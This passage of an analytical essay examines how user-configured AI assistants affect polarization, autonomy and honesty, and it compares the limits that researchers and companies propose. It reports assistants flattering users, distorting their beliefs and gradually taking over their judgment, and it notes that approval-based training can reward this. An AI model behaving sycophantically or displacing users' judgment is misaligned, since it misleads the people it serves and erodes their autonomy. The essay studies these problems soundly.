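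Wang and colleagues found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates, including, for the less active authors, the date of the midterm elections. The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker. They labeled the 30 percent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, but ChatGPT was at most three months old, so people almost certainly wrote many of those comments themselves. They also stress that the study measures what people posted, not what they believed. A liberal who has ChatGPT polish a reply may sound more liberal without having changed her mind.

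ChatGPT had neither custom instructions nor memory at the time, so configuration can't explain the result. If AI was the cause, a default assistant can make public debate more divided when people use it to write replies, even if asking it questions brings their views closer together.

### How far low interest in politics limits the effect

All these effects require people to pay attention to politics, and many don't. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still consume relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. It predicts that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them. It also argues that other dangers are greater, such as governments building their preferred narratives into the technology.

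Every shift in the break-even calculation shrinks if few people discuss politics with an assistant. If only a fifth ever do, the widening of 0.030 SD at 50 percent take-up falls to 0.006 SD, and any benefit from a common default shrinks by the same factor.

People who configure an assistant are probably more likely to ask about politics than people who don't, which would lower the break-even share. Low interest wouldn't change that share if it were equal in both groups. In TailorMadeTimes, voters spent more than three times as much of their time in the slanted versions as non-voters did. Suppose that 60 percent of people with a partisan assistant discuss politics with it, but only 10 percent of everyone else does. The first group then moves outward by an average of 0.030 SD and the second moves inward by an average of 0.002 SD, so the break-even share falls from 29 percent to about 6 percent,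 just above the 5 percent at the top of the earlier estimate of deliberate partisan configuration.

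## Judging whether configuration makes people more autonomous

A setting that barely changes a country's opinions can still matter a great deal to the person who uses it. People who defend configuration often argue that it makes users more autonomous, but they may mean any of four things: that users have options, act on values they endorse on reflection, think independently of the assistant, or are free of a company's unaccountable choices. A setting can increase one of these kinds of autonomy while reducing another.

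### One setting, four kinds of autonomy

Suppose a retired teacher named Ruth tells her assistant to "answer from a Catholic point of view". This setting gives her an option that the default didn't. If she has thought about her faith and would stand by it, the setting also helps her act on her own values. For example, when she asks how to divide her savings between her children and charity, the assistant starts from considerations she cares about.

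A year later, Ruth asks the assistant about every hard decision. When her son tells her he is getting divorced, she sends him the message it drafts. She still has the option and the values, but she no longer works out for herself what those values require. The company also influences what "Catholic" means in practice, and could change that meaning with an update Ruth never hears about.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell such losses apart. It considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell this person that the land is scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs ahead of wildlife, or write a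 public comment that misstates their position. Any of these can happen without the others. Accurate beliefs matter here because a person can follow their own values and still choose badly if their information is false.

Relying on AI does not always make people less autonomous. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, and that people sometimes defer to others for good reasons. If Ruth asks her AI which papal letter discusses wages, she gives up nothing important. Relying on it to judge her son's divorce is different, because she might have reached another conclusion if she had thought it through.

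An automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that severe risks of this kind were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures mostly describe the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

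### The case against averaging people's values

Gârbacea objects to training on pooled preferences because the majority's taste prevails, and adds that these losses accumulate across preferences. Suppose people disagree about formality, detail and directness, and 60 percent are in the majority on each. If the preferences are independent, a model that follows the majority on all three would fully suit only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, of people.

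Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI training, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but it is still true that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. Somebody has to choose the method, and at present that is usually the developer.

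This is a good argument against calling a default neutral. But the developer also decides which settings exist and what they do, so personalization doesn't remove the developer's influence. Gârbacea claims that personalization helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is plausible for preferences about technical detail, but if people's settings change which facts they accept, their fellow citizens may be worse off. Gârbacea also argues that users who are satisfied with a default don't know how much better a personal assistant could be, but the same reasoning applies to satisfied users of a personal assistant, who don't know what the default would have told them.

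*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) gives two further reasons to personalize an assistant's values. The first is that general principles offer limited help to someone deciding on a dying parent's care, because the right decision depends partly on that family's history. The second is that a personalized assistant can change with its user instead of continuing to defend a fixed set of values.

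### What competition between companies could achieve

Companies might serve users with different values even if none sets out to. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a mathematical model. Each company wants users to act in ways that benefit the company, and decides how its assistant will talk to each user. Each user then picks the assistant that serves her best, talks to it and acts on what she learns. The result concerns Nash equilibria, where no company can do better by changing only its own assistant.

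The result depends on a market condition with two parts:

- Each company's goals must separate by user, so that what it wants from one person doesn't depend on what other people do.
- Each user's interests must be a weighted mix of what the companies want from her, with no negative weights. No single company has to want what she wants.

Suppose a patient cares equally about how effective a drug is and how cheap it is. Company A benefits when she takes an effective drug, and company B benefits when she takes a cheap one. The scores below are invented.

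| Drug | Effectiveness (A's goal) | Low cost (B's goal) | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If A's assistant steers the patient to X, B can offer advice that leads her to Z. She switches because her value rises from 5 to 7, and B's score rises from 0 to 7. Whenever she gets less than 7, at least one company would score higher if she took Z, so that company has a reason to offer her better advice. Z is therefore the only outcome that can last, even though neither company shares her goals.

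In general, Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium

user's benefit ≥ u* − 2ε₁ − 2ε₂μ,

where u* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned model that used only information the companies share. The term ε₁ measures how far her interests are from being a mix of the companies' goals, and ε₂ how far those goals are from separating by user. The number μ depends on the weights. If the condition holds exactly, both errors are zero and she does at least as well as with that aligned model.

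Personalization matters because it lets a company improve its advice to one user without changing it for anyone else. Collina and colleagues construct a case where two companies must each give every user the same assistant. Each company wants to inform one user but wants even more to keep the other uninformed, so both assistants can end up revealing nothing useful. This case shows only that a common assistant can fail. A common assistant also serves everyone well if each company's goals are a mix of the users' own interests and its assistant can reveal all its information.

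The market condition could fail in practice. If every company profits from long conversations but a user wants short ones, no positively weighted mix of the companies' goals matches the user's. A company's goals for one user may also depend on what other users do. For example, a company that wants a candidate to win an election may care about one person's vote only if everyone else's votes leave the race close. The benchmark also leaves out anything that only one company knows, such as a drug's newly discovered side effect.

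The model also assumes that users can tell which assistant serves them best, which is hard if one assistant flatters them. Even a user who can tell may not want to switch if her current assistant holds years of memories about her.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of companies' goals could match users' interests. They used American survey data, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for companies. Mixes of several models matched the groups' answers better than any single model, and adding models improved the match. Among the ideological groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match. The guarantee may therefore be weakest for them, and defaults already serve them poorly because models' default answers tend to be closer to Democrats' views. The test measured average errors, whereas the theorem depends on the largest errors, and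 the models were not competing with each other.

Even where the theorem holds, it supports only part of the autonomy claim. The users in the model choose a company but never write a setting. Their interests are also fixed from the start, so the theorem can't show whether they would endorse those interests on reflection.

### Whether to follow old values or new ones

People's values change, which creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An assistant can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values a user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever the user now claims to value. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The assistant appeals to his vegetarian ideals, and he replies that those ideals aren't his.

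The assistant may have misunderstood him from the start, he may have changed his mind, or he may still believe in vegetarianism and be making excuses. The assistant would be wrong to hold on to the old values in the first two cases, and wrong to accept his reply in the third. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change of mind, but someone making excuses could say either.

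Acting against one's stated values can also be moral progress. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. An assistant that followed Huck's stated values would have told him to turn Jim in.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the same problem across a population. In their model, social conditions keep changing, and people gradually adjust their values to suit them. Each person's assistant keeps a picture of the person's past values and pulls them back toward it. If conditions change at a steady rate, a person's values fall behind by

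lag = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture, and w is how fast the person learns from their surroundings. With the model's standard values (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24.

Users may not notice that their values and the assistant's picture of those values are both falling behind changes in the world. They feel understood because, in the standard case, the picture is never more than 10 steps behind their values. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding how outdated the picture is.

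Assistants that update quickly do better in the model partly because it leaves out users who make excuses and treats values that fit current conditions as the best ones. Someone who resisted a harmful social trend would therefore count as lagging, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary. The numbers come from theory and simulations, not from studies of people.

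Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the assistant points out an apparent inconsistency and asks about it. It might ask the vegetarian what has changed since he gave up meat. He would have to explain why he thinks his values have changed, but not prove that the new ones are right. Lang wants a fuller explanation for sudden, large changes.

The questions could be valuable, but Lang would also have the assistant refuse to revise its picture of the user without adequate reasons. That goes too far for a setting that belongs to the user. A woman who has left her church shouldn't have to convince the assistant before it stops giving her religious advice. It could ask once and then do as she says.

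### Flattery and surface consent

An assistant that agrees with its user may seem to respect their values. Experiments on sycophancy found that people often prefer such agreement, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of this preference in ordinary use. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Regret is not a reliable warning either. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude wrote back things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that trains its assistant on approval could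 therefore unintentionally teach it to take over people's judgment.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that satisfaction doesn't establish autonomy, because someone may be happy even after an assistant has gradually replaced their judgment. It proposes looking at how the person reached the decision: whether they had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed. Ruth could check her independence by writing down what she thinks about the divorce before asking the assistant.

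### Settings that no one chose

The case for respecting a user's choice is weakest when the user didn't actually choose. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT creates nearly all of its memories automatically, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) puts the share at 95.4 percent of 7,051 updates. Yet in early 2026 OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

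OpenAI lets users delete memories or switch the feature off, which gives them some control, but they first have to discover what the assistant has stored and realize that it affects the answers they get. Journalists and researchers can examine a default on the public's behalf because it affects everyone in the same way, whereas an inferred setting may affect only one person, who doesn't know it is there. An accurate inference can still become a real choice if the assistant shows it to the user and the user decides to keep it.

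### Assistants that keep values open to inspection

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose "value-stewardship agents", assistants that would record a user's values in a form the user can read and dispute, and would separate passing wants from lasting values. If a user asked for help with "healthy living", the assistant might find out whether she cared about energy and enjoyment or about the best possible test results.

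This kind of record would hold more than a label such as "conservative". Edelman and colleagues warn that free-text answers often contain slogans, which may express loyalty to a group rather than a person's own values. In their alternative, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. When asked how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they cared about whether she could talk to trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith.

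Those people may have discovered what they really valued, or a polite interviewer may have led them toward an answer that fewer people would object to. Edelman and colleagues say that distinguishing moral help from subtle manipulation is an open problem, and that work on such structured models of values is still mostly theoretical.

Inspection can also change the values it is supposed to reveal. Yun and colleagues found that some participants revised their understanding of themselves after reading a model's explanations of their values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The model's predictions were too unreliable to justify that confidence.

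One safeguard is to have users describe their values before they see the assistant's version. Gârbacea recommends that the values users enter override inferred ones, and that users be able to correct single entries or reset the whole profile.

### Duties of loyalty

A readable profile shows users what an assistant has recorded about them, but not what the company is trying to achieve with it. Lange (2026), a different philosopher from Lang, argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers owe long-term users the kind of duties a trustee owes a beneficiary. The developer controls things that matter to the user's welfare, the user can't check how it exercises that control, and the product's design invites the user to rely on it. A general-purpose assistant can meet these conditions after months of use with custom instructions and stored personal details.

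Lange derives four duties for the company. Loyalty means not putting its own interests ahead of the user's. Care means looking for harms that users can't detect themselves. Good faith limits the purposes for which the company may change the assistant, and candor means telling users about important changes.

Loyalty is the most demanding duty. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaches it even if the investment does well, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision. A company would also breach it by putting engagement ahead of users' interests when deciding how the assistant adapts to them, even if no user was harmed. The company would have to remove the conflict, shield its design decisions from it, or stop the activity. Lange suggests, among other measures, separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's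 behavior, and recording why the company made each decision.

Under these duties, Ruth would get advance notice of an update that changed her Catholic setting, with reasons she could understand. The duties would make the company's choices more accountable without giving her control over it. They would also protect long-term users who had never changed a setting, so this part of autonomy doesn't depend on configuration.

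Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that the duties are hard to enforce on a large scale, and that the label could displace stronger rules. In response, Lange applies the duties only to extended use of assistants and presents them as an addition to regulation. This partly answers the objection about displacing stronger rules, but not the one about the conflict of interest. Lange concedes that it is hard, with current methods, to separate engagement from the goals companies train their assistants to pursue. The duty of care also has a drawback, because a company has to observe its users more closely to detect harms that develop slowly.

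### A short test for any setting

Four questions can help a user or a company judge a particular setting:

1. **Does the user know about it?** She should be able to see that the setting is on, and whether she chose it or the assistant inferred it.
2. **Does she understand it?** She should be able to predict roughly how it will change an answer, including on topics she wasn't thinking of when she chose it.
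3. **Can she reverse it?** Deleting the instruction is not enough if old conversations keep steering the assistant. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a related point about assistants that carry out tasks: having the final say over whether to use a result doesn't by itself give someone control over what it does.
4. **Does she still endorse it after seeing what it leaves out?** The assistant could show her two answers to the same question, one with the setting and one without, and point out the most important considerations that appear in only one.

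Ruth's instruction passes the first question because she wrote it. It may fail the second if she expects it to affect only moral advice but it also changes what the assistant tells her about a medical treatment. For the third, she can delete the instruction, but she should check whether the assistant has also saved her religion to memory. For the fourth, she could compare the default assistant's answer about her son's divorce with the answer from her version. If only the default suggests asking him how he is coping, she might keep the setting for questions about doctrine and turn it off for questions about her family.

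By contrast, the diesel van owner's setting fails the first question, however much she likes the answers, because her assistant guessed her politics from a heating bill and a church reading. To fix that, the company would have to show her the guess and ask whether she wants the assistant to use it.

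## Deciding which values users may change

A company shouldn't offer every setting that passes all four of those questions. A father might tell his assistant to treat vaccines as useless, understand what the instruction does, know how to delete it, and stand by it after reading the opposing arguments. His child's classmates would still bear some of the risk. So a company also needs limits that apply to everyone.

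A developer can set limits by subject, such as letting users change the assistant's tone but not the facts it states. It can also set them by method, such as following a user's written instructions about politics but not acting on guesses about which party the user supports.

### Three tiers of limits

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) proposed a system of limits before ChatGPT began adapting to individual users. It separated whether users may personalize a kind of answer at all from how far they may do so. A company might let users have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one. It might also let the assistant express different political views to different users within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Limits can also be requirements, such as including several viewpoints in every answer about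 legalizing cannabis, whatever the user's settings.

The proposal has three tiers:

- **Tier one** covers answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The developer of the model must block these.
- **Tier two** covers anything else that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, decides to ban or require.
- **Tier three** covers what users choose for themselves within the remaining space.

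No tier can override the one above it. Suppose a church builds an app on a licensed model. The model's developer blocks threats, the church requires answers that follow its catechism, and a parishioner asks for short answers in Spanish. The parishioner can't switch off the catechism requirement, and the church can't switch off the block on threats.

Kirk and colleagues listed eleven risks that such limits should reduce. Six affect individuals: the effort of giving feedback, over-reliance, reinforcement of existing biases, profiling, treating the assistant as human, and loss of privacy. The other five affect society: unequal access, polarization, malicious use, job losses, and environmental damage.

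Some of these worries have held up better than others. Kirk and colleagues predicted that users would do unpaid work by rating answers, but automatic memory has reduced that work and made profiling a bigger problem. The warning about polarization drew on social media research, but later experiments in that field have mostly found small effects or none.

The researchers acknowledged that they had not settled what belongs in each tier, apart from illegal content. Most false statements are legal, so their framework lets companies decide whether a user may have an assistant that denies the evidence on vaccines.

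### A floor under every user's settings

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, offer an answer to that question. They argue that AI should not simply adopt people's values, because some widely held values do serious damage. They divide an assistant's behavior into three layers:

- **Style** includes language, formality, local conventions and assumptions about details the user has left out. It can vary freely.
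- **Legitimate trade-offs** are choices between values that reasonable people rank differently. These can also vary.
- **The floor** consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. It stays the same for everyone.

Most moral and political settings belong in the middle layer. A user could have her assistant give liberty more weight than equality when it discusses taxes, but it would still have to report accurately who pays them.

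Kazeev and Phan also use three terms from earlier research for the ways an AI can handle disagreement, such as over whether a country should admit more immigrants. Under Overton pluralism, every answer sets out the range of reasonable views. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the spread of opinion in the population, so if 40 percent of people want more immigration, about 40 percent of answers favor it. Under steerable pluralism, the user picks an outlook and the model answers from it.

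An assistant with user-chosen values is an example of steerable pluralism. Overton pluralism is less likely to cause fragmentation, because people who disagree read the same answer, but it doesn't give them advice based on their own ethics. Distributional pluralism suits survey simulations better than assistants, because two neighbors could get opposite answers by chance. Kazeev and Phan would allow the Overton and steerable kinds, but only above the floor.

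They describe the floor in terms of constrained optimization. Of all possible answers y, the assistant should choose the one that

maximizes competence(y), subject to y being accurate, honest and lawful.

The assistant can't give a false answer, however useful it might be. It can write a persuasive sales pitch, for instance, but can't invent a customer testimonial. The rule also covers well-meant lies. If the assistant exaggerates a runner's chances of finishing a marathon, she may train harder and finish, but it has still deceived her. When no useful answer satisfies all three constraints, the assistant can refuse.

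Kazeev and Phan would not make this floor absolute, because they accept that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. They would still hold assistants to a higher standard of honesty than the society around them.

### What companies let users change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, sets out a "chain of command" with five levels of authority. In the October 2025 version, they are, from highest to lowest:

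1. **Root:** rules that nobody can override in a conversation, such as the ban on praising violent extremism.
2. **System:** rules that only OpenAI can change.
3. **Developer:** instructions from companies that build products on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from users, along with default rules that users can override explicitly.
5. **Guideline:** default rules that can also give way to hints, such as the context or the user's history.

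The difference between the last two levels matters most for configuration. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places tone and style among the guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity at the user level. ChatGPT may therefore shorten its answers for a user who seems to like short ones, but it should not start answering as a conservative for a user who seems to be one until he asks. OpenAI writes that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". By that standard, even the slight lean toward users' parties in the Princeton audit is arguably a failure.

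The *Model Spec* lets users ask an assistant to match its answers to their own viewpoint, and OpenAI's 2026 article applies the same principle to facts. If someone wants "a different factual stance", OpenAI thinks an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. But friends who later hear the answer from that user can't see the instruction.

OpenAI also promises that customization and personalization in ChatGPT will never override any principle above the guideline level, which would include objectivity. The company probably means that its features must not change ChatGPT's politics unless the user requests it. But custom instructions are both a feature and a way to make requests, so it is hard to tell how the promise applies to them. A user who typed "I work for a progressive charity" to get better help with fundraising letters may not want progressive answers about taxes.

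Anthropic puts more weight on honesty. Under its January 2026 constitution, Claude should almost never lie, even to be kind. Users can ask for blunter feedback or cruder language. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer opinions, but it can argue for a position on request. It can also explain what a religious teaching requires without endorsing it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists three parts of the honesty standard: asserting only what the model believes to be true, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions through framing.

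Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, it emphasizes human control by requiring models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Those principles don't settle whether a user can change an assistant's tone, moral outlook, political stance or factual claims, since an assistant that obeys every order to shut down could still tell each user whatever they wanted to hear.

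The other rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Tone | Moral outlook | Political stance | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within the company's limits | Yes, within the company's limits | The company decides |
| Kazeev and Phan | Yes | Yes, above the floor | Yes, above the floor | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, and it can adapt without a request | By explicit instruction | By explicit instruction | By explicit instruction, within fixed safety rules |
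| Anthropic | Yes | Claude can answer within a stated framework | Claude can argue a side on request | No, except where nobody expects a sincere statement, as in fiction |

### Six requests from two users

Suppose Daniel tells his assistant, "I'm a conservative Christian. Answer from that outlook," and Maya tells hers, "I'm a secular progressive. Answer from that outlook." Each then makes three requests.

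| Type of request | Daniel | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "My daughter is moving in with her boyfriend. What should I say to her?" | "My parents want us to baptize our baby. Should we agree?" |
| One-sided essay | "Argue that public money should pay for religious schools." | "Argue that churches should lose their tax exemptions." |
| False claim | "Write a leaflet stating that abortion causes breast cancer." | "Write a leaflet stating that nuclear power kills more people than coal for the same amount of electricity." |

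The requests for advice are the easiest. All the rules in the previous table let the assistant start from Daniel's belief that couples should marry before living together, and from Maya's belief that parents shouldn't make religious promises they don't mean. Evidence alone can't refute these values. But the assistant should not tell Daniel that couples who live together first always divorce. If Daniel had never written his instruction, and ChatGPT had only stored a note that he goes to church, OpenAI's rules would not let it assume that he wants Christian advice.

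The essays are also acceptable under both companies' rules. Under the *Model Spec*, it is a violation to refuse to write a one-sided essay arguing for a three-story limit on city buildings. Kazeev and Phan would allow persuasion but not fabrication, so Maya's essay could leave out the food banks that churches run but couldn't invent a figure for the lost tax revenue. Under Kirk and colleagues' framework, a company could add a requirement, such as a short note on the other side's case.

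The rules differ most on the leaflets. Large studies have found that abortion does not cause breast cancer, and coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Kazeev and Phan's floor and Anthropic's constitution both rule out stating the opposite of either finding as fact. The assistant could instead offer Daniel a leaflet with moral arguments against abortion, and Maya one about the cost of nuclear plants or the problem of storing their waste.

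OpenAI's rules are less clear. By default, ChatGPT should not change the factual part of an answer to agree with a user. But explicit instructions can override the truthfulness default, and Daniel and Maya have both given them. One example in the *Model Spec* allows ChatGPT to invent government statistics for a satirical article because nobody expects them to be true, whereas people who read a leaflet about cancer do expect the truth. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead others may break its usage policies, but that rule mainly covers what people do with text that ChatGPT may already have written. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

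A company could resolve this by considering who is making the claim. Its assistant could write Daniel's claim as a line for a character in a play, or report that some campaigners make it, but it would not assert the claim in a leaflet or in answer to a question about cancer. The company should also test requests in pairs. If the assistant writes Daniel's leaflet with a warning but refuses to write Maya's, it is applying neutral rules in a partisan way.

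### True answers that leave things out

Emphasis is harder to regulate than falsehood, and in the Princeton audit, memory changed ChatGPT's answers mainly by changing what they emphasized. Suppose Daniel and Maya both ask whether private school vouchers help children learn, and that three good studies find a benefit and three find none. Daniel's assistant describes only the studies that found a benefit, and Maya's describes only the others. Every sentence in both answers is true, but Daniel and Maya now have opposite ideas of what the research found.

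The *Model Spec* lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering, but its ban covers steering in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda, and the outlook here is the user's. OpenAI also counts withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as lying, but users can override the default against it. The instruction "Answer from that outlook" is unclear about whether Daniel wanted the other three studies left out.

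Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty excludes answers left "strategically incomplete" to win approval, but they let an assistant use framing and emphasis when the truth is unwelcome, as a tactful doctor would. Anthropic's standard comes closest to covering the voucher example because it excludes false impressions created by framing, though someone still has to judge when an impression is false.

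A company could test this by showing Daniel's answer to one group of readers and Maya's to another, then asking both groups how many of the six studies found a benefit. If the groups give different numbers, the setting has changed what people believe about the evidence. If they give the same number but disagree about whether vouchers are fair, the setting has affected only their values.

OpenAI's tests are probably too small to detect such differences. To check whether its models follow the *Model Spec*, OpenAI uses 596 prompts covering 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. A few prompts can reveal an obvious lie or an unnecessary refusal, but not a slight change in emphasis.

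### Who decides what counts as a fact

The main objection to a fixed floor is that someone has to define it. If companies decide which claims users may not change, they regain some of the power that configuration was supposed to take from them. They may also be wrong about those claims. In early 2020, American health officials advised healthy people not to wear masks in public, but reversed this advice in April. An assistant that treated the original advice as beyond dispute would have kept users from considering a view that officials soon adopted.

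Kazeev and Phan reply that outside tests can replace a company's opinion. One such test is calibration. If an assistant gives many claims a 70 percent chance of being true, about 70 percent of them should turn out true. This works for forecasts and other claims that eventually get a clear answer. Calibration can't settle when human life acquires moral worth, and many political claims mix facts with values. Even a practical recommendation may depend on a choice of goal. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that people could judge advice about schools by its effect on earnings, independence or civic cohesion.

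A less demanding rule would ask for consistency. Let r(c, u) be the probability that an assistant reports for factual claim c to a user with settings u. The rule is

r(c, u₁) = r(c, u₂)

for any two users who ask about the same claim. If the evidence on vouchers is evenly split, both Daniel and Maya should hear that. If it changes, both answers should change. The company doesn't need an official list of truths, because it only has to stop settings from affecting the estimate, and users can still argue with it or ask for the best case against it. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Everyone could get the same wrong estimate, so outsiders would still need a way to challenge it.

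Another reply is that public rules are better than hidden ones, even if a company writes them. OpenAI compares the *Model Spec* to a constitution supplemented by case law, in which people can see the principles, argue about difficult examples and propose changes. The company argues that a more intelligent model couldn't replace this process, because intelligence alone doesn't show which ethical trade-offs to make. Publishing the rules makes it easier to hold a company to them, but doesn't give the public a vote on what they should be.

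### Asking the public where the limits should be

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes one way to give the public more say in a language model's principles before it is trained. The method gathers people's preferences through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and turns them into a written constitution, which developers then train the model to follow.

In OpenAI's survey, more than 1,000 people each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. They did not read the *Model Spec*. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the *Model Spec*, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree 50 percent of the time.

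Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So the survey supports OpenAI's general principles better than the exact limits on political and factual settings, where the company most needs guidance.

The survey also had weaknesses that more participants would not fix. OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and did not ask them to approve its final proposals. The model that applied the *Model Spec* had learned from human preferences, which could have influenced its rankings. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command. The public therefore had more influence over defaults that users can already override than over limits they can't.

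*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) used data from the same study to find out why people preferred certain answers. Participants rated and wrote criteria for a good reply, such as "give a factual reply only". The full collection has about 15 criteria per prompt, and they often conflict. A shorter version has up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen from the highest rated.

One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. One criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. The shorter version of the criteria includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter criteria often reflect the dominant views among participants, so a consultation can drop a religious minority's concerns without anyone deciding to.

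They then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, while the scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75 percent of pairs. A consultation like this is better at finding a default that suits the group than at predicting what one member wants, which is an argument for letting people configure their assistants within common limits.

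Kazeev and Phan also distrust consultation because a fair procedure can approve harmful values if enough participants hold them. They point out, too, that the public makes systematic factual errors. For example, typical respondents in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who have been vaccinated. Such errors are a good reason not to settle factual questions by vote, such as whether abortion causes breast cancer, but a weaker reason to keep the public out of decisions about rights, such as whether Daniel and Maya may have one-sided essays.

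Even on those questions, a company can ignore the result. LLMBase reports substantial support among participants for more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The refusal may be sensible. Participants judged single conversations, and a message that seems harmless in one could be dangerous if a campaign sent every voter a different version. A better survey would ask people to choose one rule for everyone and remind them that any freedom they give Daniel will also go to Maya.

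## Deciding who supplies the settings

Once a company has decided which values may vary, somebody has to write the settings. Ruth, the retired teacher, typed "answer from a Catholic point of view" herself and left the model to interpret it. The company that makes her assistant could instead offer a ready-made Catholic persona. Or she could pick a package from a third party, such as her diocese, a hospital chaplaincy or a group of lay Catholics who disagree with the bishops about divorce.

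There is little research on such packages for assistants. But reformers have debated a very similar option for social media since 2020, and one network now offers it to more than 45 million users.

### The Stanford proposal

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting people choose who filters their social media. The group called such filters middleware and described them as "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers", according to *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), a report that grew out of a later symposium on the idea.

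The group's main worry was concentrated power. A few companies decide what billions of people see, and the public elects neither their leaders nor votes on their policies. Such a company could sway an election, either deliberately or because someone had manipulated its system. Governments can't easily take over these decisions, since in the United States the First Amendment limits what they can tell platforms to show. Middleware would spread the decisions over many organizations. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2024) repeats an example from Fukuyama and colleagues in which each user would choose the fact-checking service they found most reliable, and it would filter out posts for that user alone.

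Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, breaks the making of a feed into four steps, which show where an outside filter would fit:

1. **Inventory:** the platform gathers every post the user could see.
2. **Integrity check:** it removes or demotes posts that break its rules.
3. **Candidate generation:** it narrows millions of posts to a few hundred.
4. **Ranking:** it scores those posts, often by how likely the user is to react, and puts them in order.

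Today the platform does all four. Under the fullest version of middleware, it would keep only the first. Suppose a woman chooses a filter run by a newspaper. When she opens the app, the platform gives the newspaper's software access to the posts she is allowed to see. The software discards some, scores the rest and sends back an ordered list, which the app displays. Her neighbor's church could run a different filter on the same inventory.

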